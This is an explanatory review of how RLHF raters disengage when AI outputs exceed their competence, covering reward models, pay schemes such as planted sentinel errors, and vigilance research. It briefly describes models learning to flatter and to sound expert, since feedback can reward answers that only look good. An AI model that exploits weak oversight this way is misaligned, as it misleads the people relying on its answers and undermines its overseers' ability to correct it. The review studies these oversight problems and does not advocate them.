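# Rater motivation and disengagement when AI outputs exceed the rater's competence

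## What raters do, and what can happen when the model knows more

Companies that build AI models train them partly on the judgments of raters, people they pay to compare, grade or correct the models' outputs. This assumes that a careful rater can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is mostly reasonable for a joke or a holiday itinerary but much less so for a drug dose or a legal brief. Models write fluently about both of these harder subjects. When an output is, or seems, beyond a rater's ability to check, the rater may carry on as best they can, try less, trust the model, guess, decline to answer, or hand the job to another AI.

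### One item, from prompt to trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that raters would probably prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the template. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers, which the team used to fine-tune the language model GPT-3. The contractors then compared outputs from the resulting models, and the team used the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score an output. The team used the reward model's scores to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 further. Raters compare outputs because this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, according to the review *Reinforcement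 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

In a hypothetical item, a doctor has just prescribed the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the prompt asks whether the warfarin needs any attention. Answer A has four tidy paragraphs under headings and states flatly that the two drugs do not interact. Answer B, which is shorter and correct, warns that the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding, so the patient needs an early blood test and perhaps a lower warfarin dose. The rater has no medical training and sees two fluent answers, of which A sounds more certain.

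The rater marks a choice, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly reduce this scale to a plain A or B before training. The resulting preference label records which output the rater judged better, but not why or whether the rater checked anything.

The reward model then gives each answer a number, r. In the usual form, called Bradley-Terry, the predicted chance that a rater picks B over A depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

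P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the labels. If raters who understand the question choose B nine times in ten, the gap that fits is about 2.2 in B's favour. If half of those raters are replaced by people who flip a coin, B's share drops to 70% and the gap to about 0.85, which still favours B. If the same half are instead replaced by people who always choose A because it sounds surer, B's share drops to 45% and the gap slightly favours A, the wrong answer. A real reward model fits many thousands of items at once and picks up general features such as tone, so a habit that many raters share probably matters more than this single item suggests.

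In the last step, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human labels. If the reward model has learned to score flat denials above careful warnings, no rater is there to correct it.

### Who does the rating in 2026

Dzieza and Field's *Feeding the machine* (2025), a feature in The Verge, traces how the workforce changed. Crowds on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled early image datasets, earning pennies for identifying dogs and cats. Chatbots needed more careful judges, and companies such as Surge AI built smaller pools of vetted contractors paid around $30 an hour. Then there was a rush to recruit software engineers, lawyers, doctors and physicists. The newer groups have mostly added to the older ones rather than replacing them, because AI companies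 still buy the older kinds of data.

The expert end of the market is large. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Pay varies widely, even within one field. For medicine and nursing work advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $180 an hour at one platform and $37 at another, so "medical expert" probably covers very different people. Even when experts are available, the warfarin question may not reach one. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reported that a new rule at GlobalLogic, a Google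 contractor, stopped raters from skipping prompts outside their expertise.

Software has replaced raters for some tasks. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check a result against a known solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. For open-ended work they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time. Dzieza and Field describe an OpenAI medical benchmark in which an answer about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. People still write many of these rubrics, and a single one can take ten hours or more. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preference labels are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

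AI models also produce preference labels directly. Lambert puts the cost at under a cent per label in 2026, compared with $1 to more than $10 for a human label. According to Lambert, leading AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The book describes one arrangement that sends the hard items to people and the rest to an AI. This is a sensible use of money, but it concentrates human work on the items where raters are most likely to lack the knowledge they need.

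### Effort and competence

Two raters can both wrongly choose answer A for different reasons. One reads both answers twice, searches for the drug names and misunderstands the results. The other picks the longer answer after six seconds. The first rater lacks competence, which is how often a rater would judge an item correctly at full effort. The second may or may not be competent, but certainly lacks effort, which is the attention and checking a rater puts into an item. The employer usually cannot see effort. A fall in effort is called disengagement, and it doesn't always shorten the recorded time, because a rater can leave the item open and look at a phone.

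Competence also depends on the tools and time available. A layperson with a search engine and ten minutes could probably establish that warfarin and this antibiotic interact. If both answers mentioned the interaction but disagreed about how far to cut the dose, the same search probably wouldn't settle which was right.

Educational testing has a ready-made way of writing this down. Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing*, describe a model in which a test-taker either works at a question, with a chance of success that depends on ability, or guesses rapidly and succeeds at chance level. Carry that over to a choice between two answers. A rater who works on a share e of the items, and judges those correctly with probability c, has

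accuracy = e × c + (1 − e) × 0.5

A rater with c = 0.9 who works on half the items scores 0.7, the same as a rater with c = 0.7 who works on all of them. Better pay or closer checking might raise the first rater's score to 0.9 but would not help the second, who needs training, better tools or different items. When c is 0.5, e drops out of the formula, so effort does not improve accuracy, and a rater who notices this has little reason to keep trying.

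The formula can overestimate accuracy because it assumes that idle raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the answer that sounds more confident can score well below 0.5 on items like the warfarin one.

### Five responses and the traces they leave

The mildest response to an item beyond one's competence is reduced effort, such as skimming both answers or checking one claim out of five. Deference is accepting an output because of its source or manner, without checking it, as when a rater chooses A because it reads like a consultant's letter. Guessing is giving a label that carries no information about quality, by picking at random or always clicking on the left. It resembles what survey researchers call a "non-attitude", an answer that a person with no opinion gives because the task demands one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues,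 2026) applies this idea to raters. Abstention is declining to judge, by skipping the item or answering "I don't know". Outsourcing is having an AI tool or another person do the rating and submitting it as one's own.

These overlap. Deference and guessing are often what low effort turns into, but a rater can also guess after twenty honest minutes.

Employers see all this only through time logs, agreement between raters, skip rates, and results on gold items, which are items with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. A sentinel item is a gold item on which the employer knows the AI's output is wrong, so only a rater who checks will pass. The traces below are what one would expect from the definitions.

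| Response | Time per item | Agreement with other raters | Gold items | Skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced effort | Usually shorter; unchanged if the rater idles | Lower, unless raters share a shortcut | More misses, even on easy items | Little change, or more quick skips |
| Deference | Often short | High if the same cue sways everyone | Passes where the confident answer is right; fails sentinels | Few |
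| Guessing | Short, or long after a failed attempt | About 50% on a two-way choice | About 50% | Few |
| Abstention | Short or long | Higher on the remaining items, as hard ones drop out | Fewer attempts | Many, mostly on hard topics |
| Outsourcing | Short, or ordinary if the rater waits | High among users of the same tool | As good as the tool | Few |

Response time can be a misleading measure of effort, both when raters answer quickly and when they skip quickly. Test researchers flag an answer as a rapid guess when it takes less time than some threshold. Welling and colleagues caution that a single threshold ignores differences between questions, and that one chosen by eye for each question can flag people who were working. A cardiologist, for example, might need only fifteen seconds to judge the warfarin item. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes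 a measure of test-taking effort that counts "rapid omits" as well as rapid guesses, with a cut-off at 10% of the average time on the question or 10 seconds, whichever is lower. By that rule, a rater who skips the warfarin item at a glance shows low effort, though the rater may be right that they don't know enough to judge it.

High agreement is more troublesome to interpret because it can come from competent raters or from deferential ones drawn to A by the same headings and assured tone. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse this weakness in payment schemes that compare raters with one another. Raters can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe, without ever evaluating the item. The paper proposes comparing some reports with trusted answers.

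Gold items do that, but only to the extent that they resemble the rest of the work. An employer needs to know the answers, so gold items are probably mostly clear-cut questions, and a rater could pass every one and still be unable to judge the warfarin dose. A rater who defers to the confident answer will often pass ordinary gold items too, because that answer is often right. Sentinels should catch deference, but they will not catch outsourcing if the AI tool spots the error.

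Raters who try and fail can look identical to raters who guess, since both may be right about half the time on a two-way choice. Repeating the item a week later helps somewhat to distinguish them. Ghafouri and colleagues treat inconsistent answers to the same item as a mark of a non-attitude, whereas a rater with a settled but mistaken belief about warfarin would make the same mistake twice. However, a rater who always picks the longer answer would also repeat the mistake, so repetition can't distinguish that rater from one with a mistaken belief.

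Abstention should be the easiest response to see where the interface allows it, though the instructions and scoring can still hide it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind in which raters could choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip. The instructions asked them to try to avoid both, and the analysis counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. Where there is no such option, a rater who would rather abstain has to submit something, probably a guess.

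### Rating an output and receiving advice

Much of the research on how people rely on AI concerns advice. A person has to answer a question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and an AI recommends an answer. The person can copy that answer without effort and will then be right as often as the AI is.

A rater comparing two answers has no single model answer to copy. Both answers often come from the same model or close relatives, so even trusting the model completely gives the rater no reason to prefer either one. The closest effortless options are picking the more confident-sounding answer or picking at random, and neither gives the rater the model's accuracy as copying does.

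Some rating tasks are more like taking advice than others. A rater who grades a single output as correct or incorrect can simply approve it, which is nearly copying. The resulting errors raise the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. Other raters get AI advice about the outputs they are rating, as in scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to keep human judgment reliable when the AI is more capable than the human. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, some raters worked alone, while others saw material from an AI assistant, which in some versions included a verdict they could copy. Findings about advice should therefore carry over best to assisted rating, less well to approving single outputs, and least to unaided comparisons.

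### Better than the rater, or only better-sounding

A model outperforms a rater on a class of questions when it answers them correctly more often than the rater, at full effort, could judge the answers correctly. It can also only seem to outperform the rater, through length, formatting, technical vocabulary or a confident tone. Lambert lists wordiness, formatting habits and flattery among the biases in preference data. Dzieza and Field observe that even when experts do the judging, the resulting models often just sound more expert. Both can happen in the same answer, which might be right about a drug interaction and wrong about the dose.

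A rater who defers to a model that knows more will submit mostly correct approvals, but those labels carry no information about where the model fails. If the model only sounds expert, a rater who defers to it will approve wrong answers, and training on those labels rewards sounding expert. Jain and colleagues describe the general danger as feedback that rewards behaviour that looks good on the surface but isn't. The rater with no medical training would struggle to tell which kind of model wrote answer A.

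A rater's accuracy depends on what they can check, but merely believing that the model knows more may be enough to reduce their effort. A rater convinced that the model is far ahead of them may stop checking even items where they would have caught the mistake, such as a weekly total that does not match the daily doses listed above it.

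## Economic models of why a rater would stop checking

Economists usually study unobserved work with a principal-agent model. An employer (the principal) sets a pay rule, and a worker (the agent) chooses how much effort to make by weighing the pay against the burden of the work. Since 2025, several papers have added an AI to this model. They show what a self-interested worker would do under stated assumptions, not what raters actually do. Most describe someone who reviews or corrects a single AI output, so they apply best to raters who approve or grade single outputs and need some adapting for raters who compare two.

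### Paying for correct answers

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that as an AI becomes more reliable, an employer has to pay reviewers more to check its work carefully, because they seldom find anything wrong. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, a rational firm might then delay adopting a better AI, drop the human check, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

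Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general version. An AI assistant answers each item and is wrong with probability p. The rater chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e) that climbs more steeply as effort rises. When the AI is wrong, the rater finds and fixes the error with probability q(e), and otherwise the wrong answer goes through. When the AI is right, the answer stays right. So

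accuracy = 1 − p × (1 − q(e))

A rater who makes no effort submits the AI's answer and scores 1 − p, where p is the share of items the AI gets wrong. Effort changes the result only on those items.

Take the simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and suppose the employer pays a reward R for each correct item. The rater's payoff is R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2. A little more effort earns Rp and costs e, so the rater stops at

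e = Rp

| AI error rate | Reward R | Effort | Expected pay per item | Errors caught per 10,000 items | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 99 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.20 | 19.84 | 20 | 80 |

When the AI's error rate drops from 20% to 1%, the rater's effort drops from 0.20 to 0.01. Raising effort back to 0.20 takes a reward of 20 units, and the employer then pays almost 10,000 units for each extra error caught. Most of that money buys no extra checking, because a rater who approved everything unread would still collect 19.80 units per item.

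An employer who only wants correct answers may not mind the collapse in checking, because the better AI leaves 99 errors instead of 1,600 even when the rater barely checks. The collapse matters much more to an employer who wants to learn where the model fails from raters, who now find one failure instead of 400. A better AI can also make the final answers less accurate. With R = 2, a rater puts in an effort of 0.8 when the AI errs 40% of the time, which leaves errors in 8% of the answers. When the AI errs 25% of the time, effort falls to 0.5 and errors remain in 12.5% of the answers.

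Cachon suggests two partial remedies in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. One is to make inspection quicker or easier. In the example, halving the cost of effort doubles the effort, though it still falls in proportion to p. The other is to use people who can judge when the AI is likely to fail. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of all items, but every error falls within a recognisable 5% of them. It is then wrong on a fifth of that group, and effort there returns to 0.20 with R still at 1.

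### How general the problem is

Yin and colleagues prove that the example is typical. If pay is linear in accuracy and the rater is risk-neutral, sustaining a given level of effort requires an expected payment of at least C/p, where C is a constant for that level of effort. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case. Random spot checks don't help, and neither do ordinary gold items, because the AI is right on those about as often as on everything else.

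The second theorem covers any pay rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for more correct answers. This includes bonuses for passing a threshold and, according to Yin and colleagues, payments for agreeing with other raters. The expected payment must still grow at least as fast as log(1/p) for a risk-neutral rater, and faster for one who dislikes risk. Pay has to respond more sharply to accuracy as accuracy approaches 100%, because effort then improves accuracy less and less. Logarithmic growth has no upper limit, but it is much slower than the growth of 1/p. As p falls from 20% to 1%, 1/p rises twentyfold while log(1/p) not quite triples.

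The proof needs one pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows p and can rewrite the contract could, in theory, avoid this constraint. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of items and the employer pays a bonus of 44 for each batch of 100, but only if the whole batch is right. A rater who checked nothing would expect one mistake per batch, so mistakes would no longer be rare. With the same cost of effort as before, this bonus sustains an effort of about 0.2 and pays around 20 units per batch on average, compared with 1,984 at a reward of 20 per item. But the employer must know the right answer to all 100 items, and to 1,000 items once the error rate falls to 0.1%, and would then have little need for the rater. The rater would also lose the bonus more than half the time, and risk-averse raters would want compensation for that.

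### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to stop relying on the AI's natural mistakes. The employer turns a random share ρ of the items into sentinels, by deliberately showing a wrong answer, and pays a bonus b for each one that the rater corrects. The rater does not know which items they are, so the chance of a bonus hangs over every item. In the simple case, a little more effort earns ρb and costs e, which gives

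e = ρb

The rater's effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. With sentinels on 5% of items and a bonus of 4, effort is 0.20 whether the AI errs on 20% of items or 1%. The employer pays an expected bonus of 0.04 per item, plus base pay and the cost of preparing the sentinels.

An employer can make sentinels by altering the AI's answers or by reusing real mistakes that earlier raters corrected. Altered answers may look odd, and raters may learn to spot them. Yin and colleagues show that effort depends on how likely the rater thinks an item is to be a sentinel. If the rater thinks an ordinary item has a 4% chance of being a sentinel, instead of the true 5%, effort on it falls from 0.20 to 0.16. If raters can recognise sentinels at a glance, effort on everything else falls to zero. Reused mistakes are harder to recognise because they are genuine. However, they include only mistakes that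 somebody caught, so they probably underrepresent errors beyond most raters' competence.

The paper reports that a labelling scheme built on sentinels cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on a Pew election survey and about 70% on protein data. The raters in these tests were simulated and behaved as the model prescribes, so the savings depend on real raters doing the same, and real raters may overreact. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a study of people who receive AI recommendations, found that bonuses targeted at moments when human effort matters could make people rely less on the AI even where it was clearly better. They also completed fewer tasks. A rater looking for planted errors might similarly change answers that were right, which Yin and colleagues' model rules out.

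### When full effort is not enough

The model also assumes that a rater at full effort finds every error (q(1) = 1). This is false for a rater with no medical training who is checking an answer about warfarin.

A small change to the model, which is not from the paper, illustrates how much depends on this assumption. Let q(e) = ke, where k is the share of wrong outputs that the rater would catch at full effort. Under sentinel pay, each unit of effort then earns only ρbk, so the rater chooses e = ρbk and catches a share ρbk² of the errors. If ρb is 0.5, a fully competent rater (k = 1) chooses effort of 0.50 and catches 50% of errors, while a rater with k = 0.3 chooses effort of 0.15 and catches 4.5%.

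Competence fell to three tenths and detection fell to less than a tenth, because lower competence reduces detection in two ways. The less competent rater finds fewer errors for the same effort, and therefore has less reason to make the effort. Raising the bonus almost sevenfold would bring this rater to full effort, but they would still catch only 30% of errors.

An employer could not tell from sentinel results alone whether a rater lacked effort or competence. A fully competent rater who makes very little effort (0.045) passes exactly as many sentinels as the less competent rater who tries three times as hard.

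When a rater compares two answers, moving from no effort to full effort raises their accuracy from 0.5 to c, their competence, however good the model is. With the same reward and cost as before, their effort is R × (c − 0.5). When R = 1, a rater who would be right 90% of the time at full effort exerts effort of 0.4. One who would be right 60% of the time exerts only 0.1, and would need a reward of 4 to reach 0.4. At c = 0.5, no reward induces any effort. Effort therefore falls as the rater's competence falls, even if the model is often wrong.

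### Raters who differ, and raters who misjudge the AI

In these examples the first bit of effort is almost no burden, so effort gets small but never quite reaches zero. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and how hard to check the AI's work. In the paper's worked case even the first minute of checking is a burden, so workers whose checking ability is below a threshold don't check at all. The decision to delegate is also all or nothing, so a small difference in ability can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything.

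Delegating to an AI without checking its output can be rational for the worker and bad for the employer. In Huang and colleagues' default numbers, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, yet workers who are slow at the task and poor at checking still do best by doing so. No worker in the model is biased or mistaken about the AI. The equivalent for a rater is having a chatbot make the judgment when reading up on drug interactions would take too long to be worthwhile.

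*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) examines a similar temptation among academic peer reviewers, who can decline a paper, review it properly, or accept it and let an AI do the work. When AI is weak, the less conscientious reviewers decline. Once it passes a certain level of capability, they accept and shirk instead, so there are more reviewers but less effort per review. If raters respond similarly, better AI tools would lead some who would have honestly skipped a task to submit an AI's label instead. The employer might welcome this at first, because skip rates would fall.

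Workers in these models know how good the AI is, but a real rater has to guess, and under pay for accuracy that guess determines effort. When R = 1, a rater who believes the AI's error rate is 1% will exert effort of 0.01, even if the true rate is 20%.

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model how such mistakes affect output. A worker divides a fixed number of hours between projects. Each project takes some time to set up, the AI attempts it, and the worker then reviews the result and fixes failures. More review raises the chance that a project succeeds but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, reviewing less as it improves is the right response, and total output never falls.

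Suppose a worker has 100 hours, each project takes one hour to set up, and an hour of review fixes a failed project 63% of the time. Without AI, the best plan yields about 32 successful projects. With an AI that succeeds by itself one time in five, a well-informed worker reviews somewhat less and completes about 36 successfully. A worker who believes the AI succeeds half the time stops reviewing and sets up 100 projects, of which only 20 succeed. Qi and Wang prove that if workers overrate the AI badly enough, a more capable AI can lower output over some range, and the worker and AI together can do worse than the worker alone. Underrating the AI is less harmful. Workers then check too much and finish too few projects, but they still gain as the AI improves.

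According to the HBS AI Institute, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested a similar worry on recruiters, that people follow AI without thinking when it seems very good. A rater paid by the task must choose between care and volume, much like Qi and Wang's worker. But the rater probably has less reason to be careful, because pay seldom depends on whether each label was right.

Experience may not correct these misjudgments. Qi and Wang note that AI performance varies a lot between tasks, that new models arrive before people have learned the old ones, and that people often find out whether the AI was right only when they followed its advice. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that people judge an AI by the features that make a task hard for humans. A rater who thinks this way may assume, after seeing a model handle a difficult diagnosis, that it can also add up seven daily doses.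 Many raters have even less evidence to learn from because they never find out whether their labels were correct. Sentinels should help in principle, because a rater who knows how often the employer plants errors has a reason to check that doesn't depend on their opinion of the AI.

### The employer may stop paying for care

Employers respond to AI as well. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Their worker chooses between high effort, which always produces a good result, and low effort, which does so with probability q. The employer sees only the result. To make high effort worthwhile, the payment for a good result has to be at least

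(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − q)

Suppose high effort costs a worker 10 and always succeeds, while low effort costs 6 and succeeds 80% of the time. The firm must pay at least 20 for success to make high effort worthwhile for the worker. If AI cuts the costs to 9 and 2, the firm must pay at least 35, even though both kinds of work have become easier. Fahn and colleagues show that a firm may then prefer to offer a low-paid job and accept low effort, which can leave both the firm and the worker worse off than before.

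For rating, the assumption seems reasonable wherever a quick skim of two polished answers produces a label that looks acceptable. It suggests that some disengagement could result from how employers design the job, with quotas and rates that only make sense if raters skim. The same job design could also lead to low competence. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a related model in which more AI assistance can reduce productivity once the model allows for how workers' skills develop.

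### When nobody knows the right answer

Sentinels and accuracy bonuses need items with known answers. Many preference items have no known answer, because sensible people disagree about which of two responses is better. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how an employer could monitor and pay raters in that case. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Careful raters still differ because each has their own preferences.

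The usual way to check a rater is to have an expert relabel some items and count how often the two agree. This works poorly on close calls. Suppose careful raters split 60 to 40 on every item, and experts do too. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a careful rater then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who flips a coin. If the split is 90 to 10, the careful rater agrees 82% of the time and is much easier to distinguish from the coin flipper. On three of the four preference datasets Liu and colleagues examined, an employer would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 items to judge one rater with reasonable confidence, even under optimistic assumptions. They note that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could hire them to do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

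They propose giving raters some items twice and counting how often the two labels match. The expected match rate is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how much a careful rater wavers. This needs no expert and no true answer, and it usually tells the employer more per item when most items are close calls. But it mixes up effort and knowledge. A rater who never wavers but flips a coin on a fifth of the items matches 90% of the time. So does a rater who reads every item carefully and can't make up their mind on a fifth of them. Paying for consistency would also reward a rater who always picks the longer answer.

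Liu and colleagues then compare ways of basing pay on such a signal. A single bonus for passing a threshold gives raters a strong reason to try only when they are close to it. Pay that rises steadily with the score benefits more from extra inspections. With four times as many inspections, the loss from being unable to observe effort falls to about a quarter under this scheme, but only to a little under half with a single bonus.

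*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses bonuses tied to gold items in preference data and concludes that these items should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. Both conditions make sense for measuring effort, but a rater who can tell easy items from hard ones could earn every bonus while guessing on the hard ones.

Another possibility is to pay raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, design such payments for comparisons. If everyone else reports honestly, each rater does best by reporting honestly too, and no other arrangement in which all raters behave alike pays more. These payments encourage raters to report what they think, but do less to prevent them from agreeing on a cue that takes little effort to judge. Gao and colleagues, who raised that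 danger, found that a simpler rule gave stronger incentives than a large class of peer-comparison schemes while using fewer trusted answers. This rule pays raters for agreeing with a trusted evaluation on a random subset of reports and pays a flat amount for the rest. It still requires a trusted evaluator, who may not exist for outputs beyond everyone's competence.

### Pride, boredom, duty and the fear of dismissal

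Most of these models reduce motivation to money and effort, with small exceptions. Fahn and colleagues mention intrinsic motivation as one reason a worker might supply some minimum effort unprompted, and *Buying the Right to Monitor* lets reviewers differ in conscientiousness. Yin and colleagues cite research on crowdworkers in which pay affected participation and quality, so money clearly matters, but the models don't show how much it matters relative to other factors.

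Including some of the factors these models omit would make their predictions less bleak. If a rater takes pride in working thoroughly, or regards it as a professional duty, and this is worth 0.3 per unit of effort, then effort in the accuracy-pay example becomes 0.3 + Rp. It falls from 0.50 to 0.31 as the AI improves, instead of from 0.20 to 0.01. This requires the rater to value thoroughness for its own sake. A rater whose satisfaction comes from catching mistakes would lose that motivation as mistakes became rarer, just as the financial incentive shrinks. A doctor reviewing drug advice might value thoroughness for its own sake, though Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

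Boredom has the opposite effect. The models assume that every hour of checking is equally unpleasant, but an hour probably feels longer when the previous five turned up no errors, so effort would fall faster than the models predict.

Fear of dismissal could improve or worsen raters' checking. Losing a job is a much bigger penalty than losing the pay for one item, so even rare checks by the employer might keep raters careful. If a job is worth 1,000 units to the rater, the employer checks 2% of items, and a single discovered mistake means dismissal, then effort is 0.20 at an AI error rate of 1%, even without an accuracy bonus. The threat is weak for a contractor with only a few days of work left. It could also lead raters to submit whatever they expect the checker to accept, which on a hard item may be the answer that sounds more confident.

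## Experiments on inspectors who rarely find a fault

In the economic models, raters check less as an AI improves because checking earns them less. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if nobody pays them by results. The people in these experiments watched dials, screened X-rays or inspected circuit boards. Most had no AI advice and none rated AI outputs, so the results apply best to raters who approve or reject one output at a time and rarely see a bad one.

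### Long watches, rare faults and reliable machines

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a "Clock Test", which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved the same distance round a plain white surface every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, and participants had to report the skips.

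The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone message an hour into the watch, encouraging participants to try harder, also improved performance sharply. Warning them to expect more skips while an aircraft crossed a supposed danger zone had no effect.

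People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. WBUR (2011) reported Wolfe's illustration, based on lab experiments, that a typical screener misses about four of 20 weapons hidden among 40 bags, but eight or nine when the 20 are hidden among 1,000 bags.

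Expertise does not prevent this low-prevalence effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine breast-screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine work than in the later session, and the difficulty of the images can't explain the gap because both used the same ones.

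A particular kind of fault can be rare even when faults in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rater who often corrects clumsy wording might likewise overlook a rarer fault, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

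The third finding concerns people who supervise a machine. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures.

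Researchers call this automation complacency. The comparison suggests that people monitor a machine less when its performance never changes. This is narrower than the summary people often give, "reliable machines make people careless", because some of the constant routines were constantly poor. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

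### Tired, bored or right to expect nothing

Inspectors may miss faults because watching uses up a limited supply of attention, or because it bores them until their minds wander. They may also learn how rare faults are and sensibly demand stronger evidence before reporting one.

Psychologists try to separate these with signal detection theory, which assumes that each item leaves the inspector with an impression of how suspicious it is. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from faulty and sound items, in standard deviations. The criterion is how suspicious an item must seem before the inspector reports it. If impressions follow bell curves of equal width, an inspector who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set the criterion at

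d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

above the average sound item, where p is the share of items with a fault. For example, take an inspector with a d′ of 3 and 1,000 items:

| Faulty items | Criterion | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Best for p = 50% | 33 of 500 | 33 |
| 10 | Unchanged | 0.7 of 10 | 66 |
| 10 | Best for p = 1% | 5 of 10 | 1 |

With the stricter criterion, the inspector makes about six mistakes instead of 67 but misses half of the ten faults. The inspector's attention and eyesight have not changed. The stricter criterion is sensible if a false alarm is as bad as a miss, but not if the employer mainly wants to find the faults.

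According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people in many vigilance studies adopt a stricter criterion without losing sensitivity, possibly because they form more rational expectations as they gain experience. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast pace.

However, a person who stops attending for a few minutes reports neither real faults nor false ones. The historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) explains that this can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity in the data. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

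Mackworth's results fit poorly with two of the explanations. If people missed skips because they had stopped expecting them, the danger-zone warning should have helped. If their attention was exhausted, a telephone message should not have revived it. But the call was also an interruption, and *The vigilance decrement* groups it with the half-hour break, so it may have relieved boredom without making anyone more determined. More than one explanation is probably right, depending on the task.

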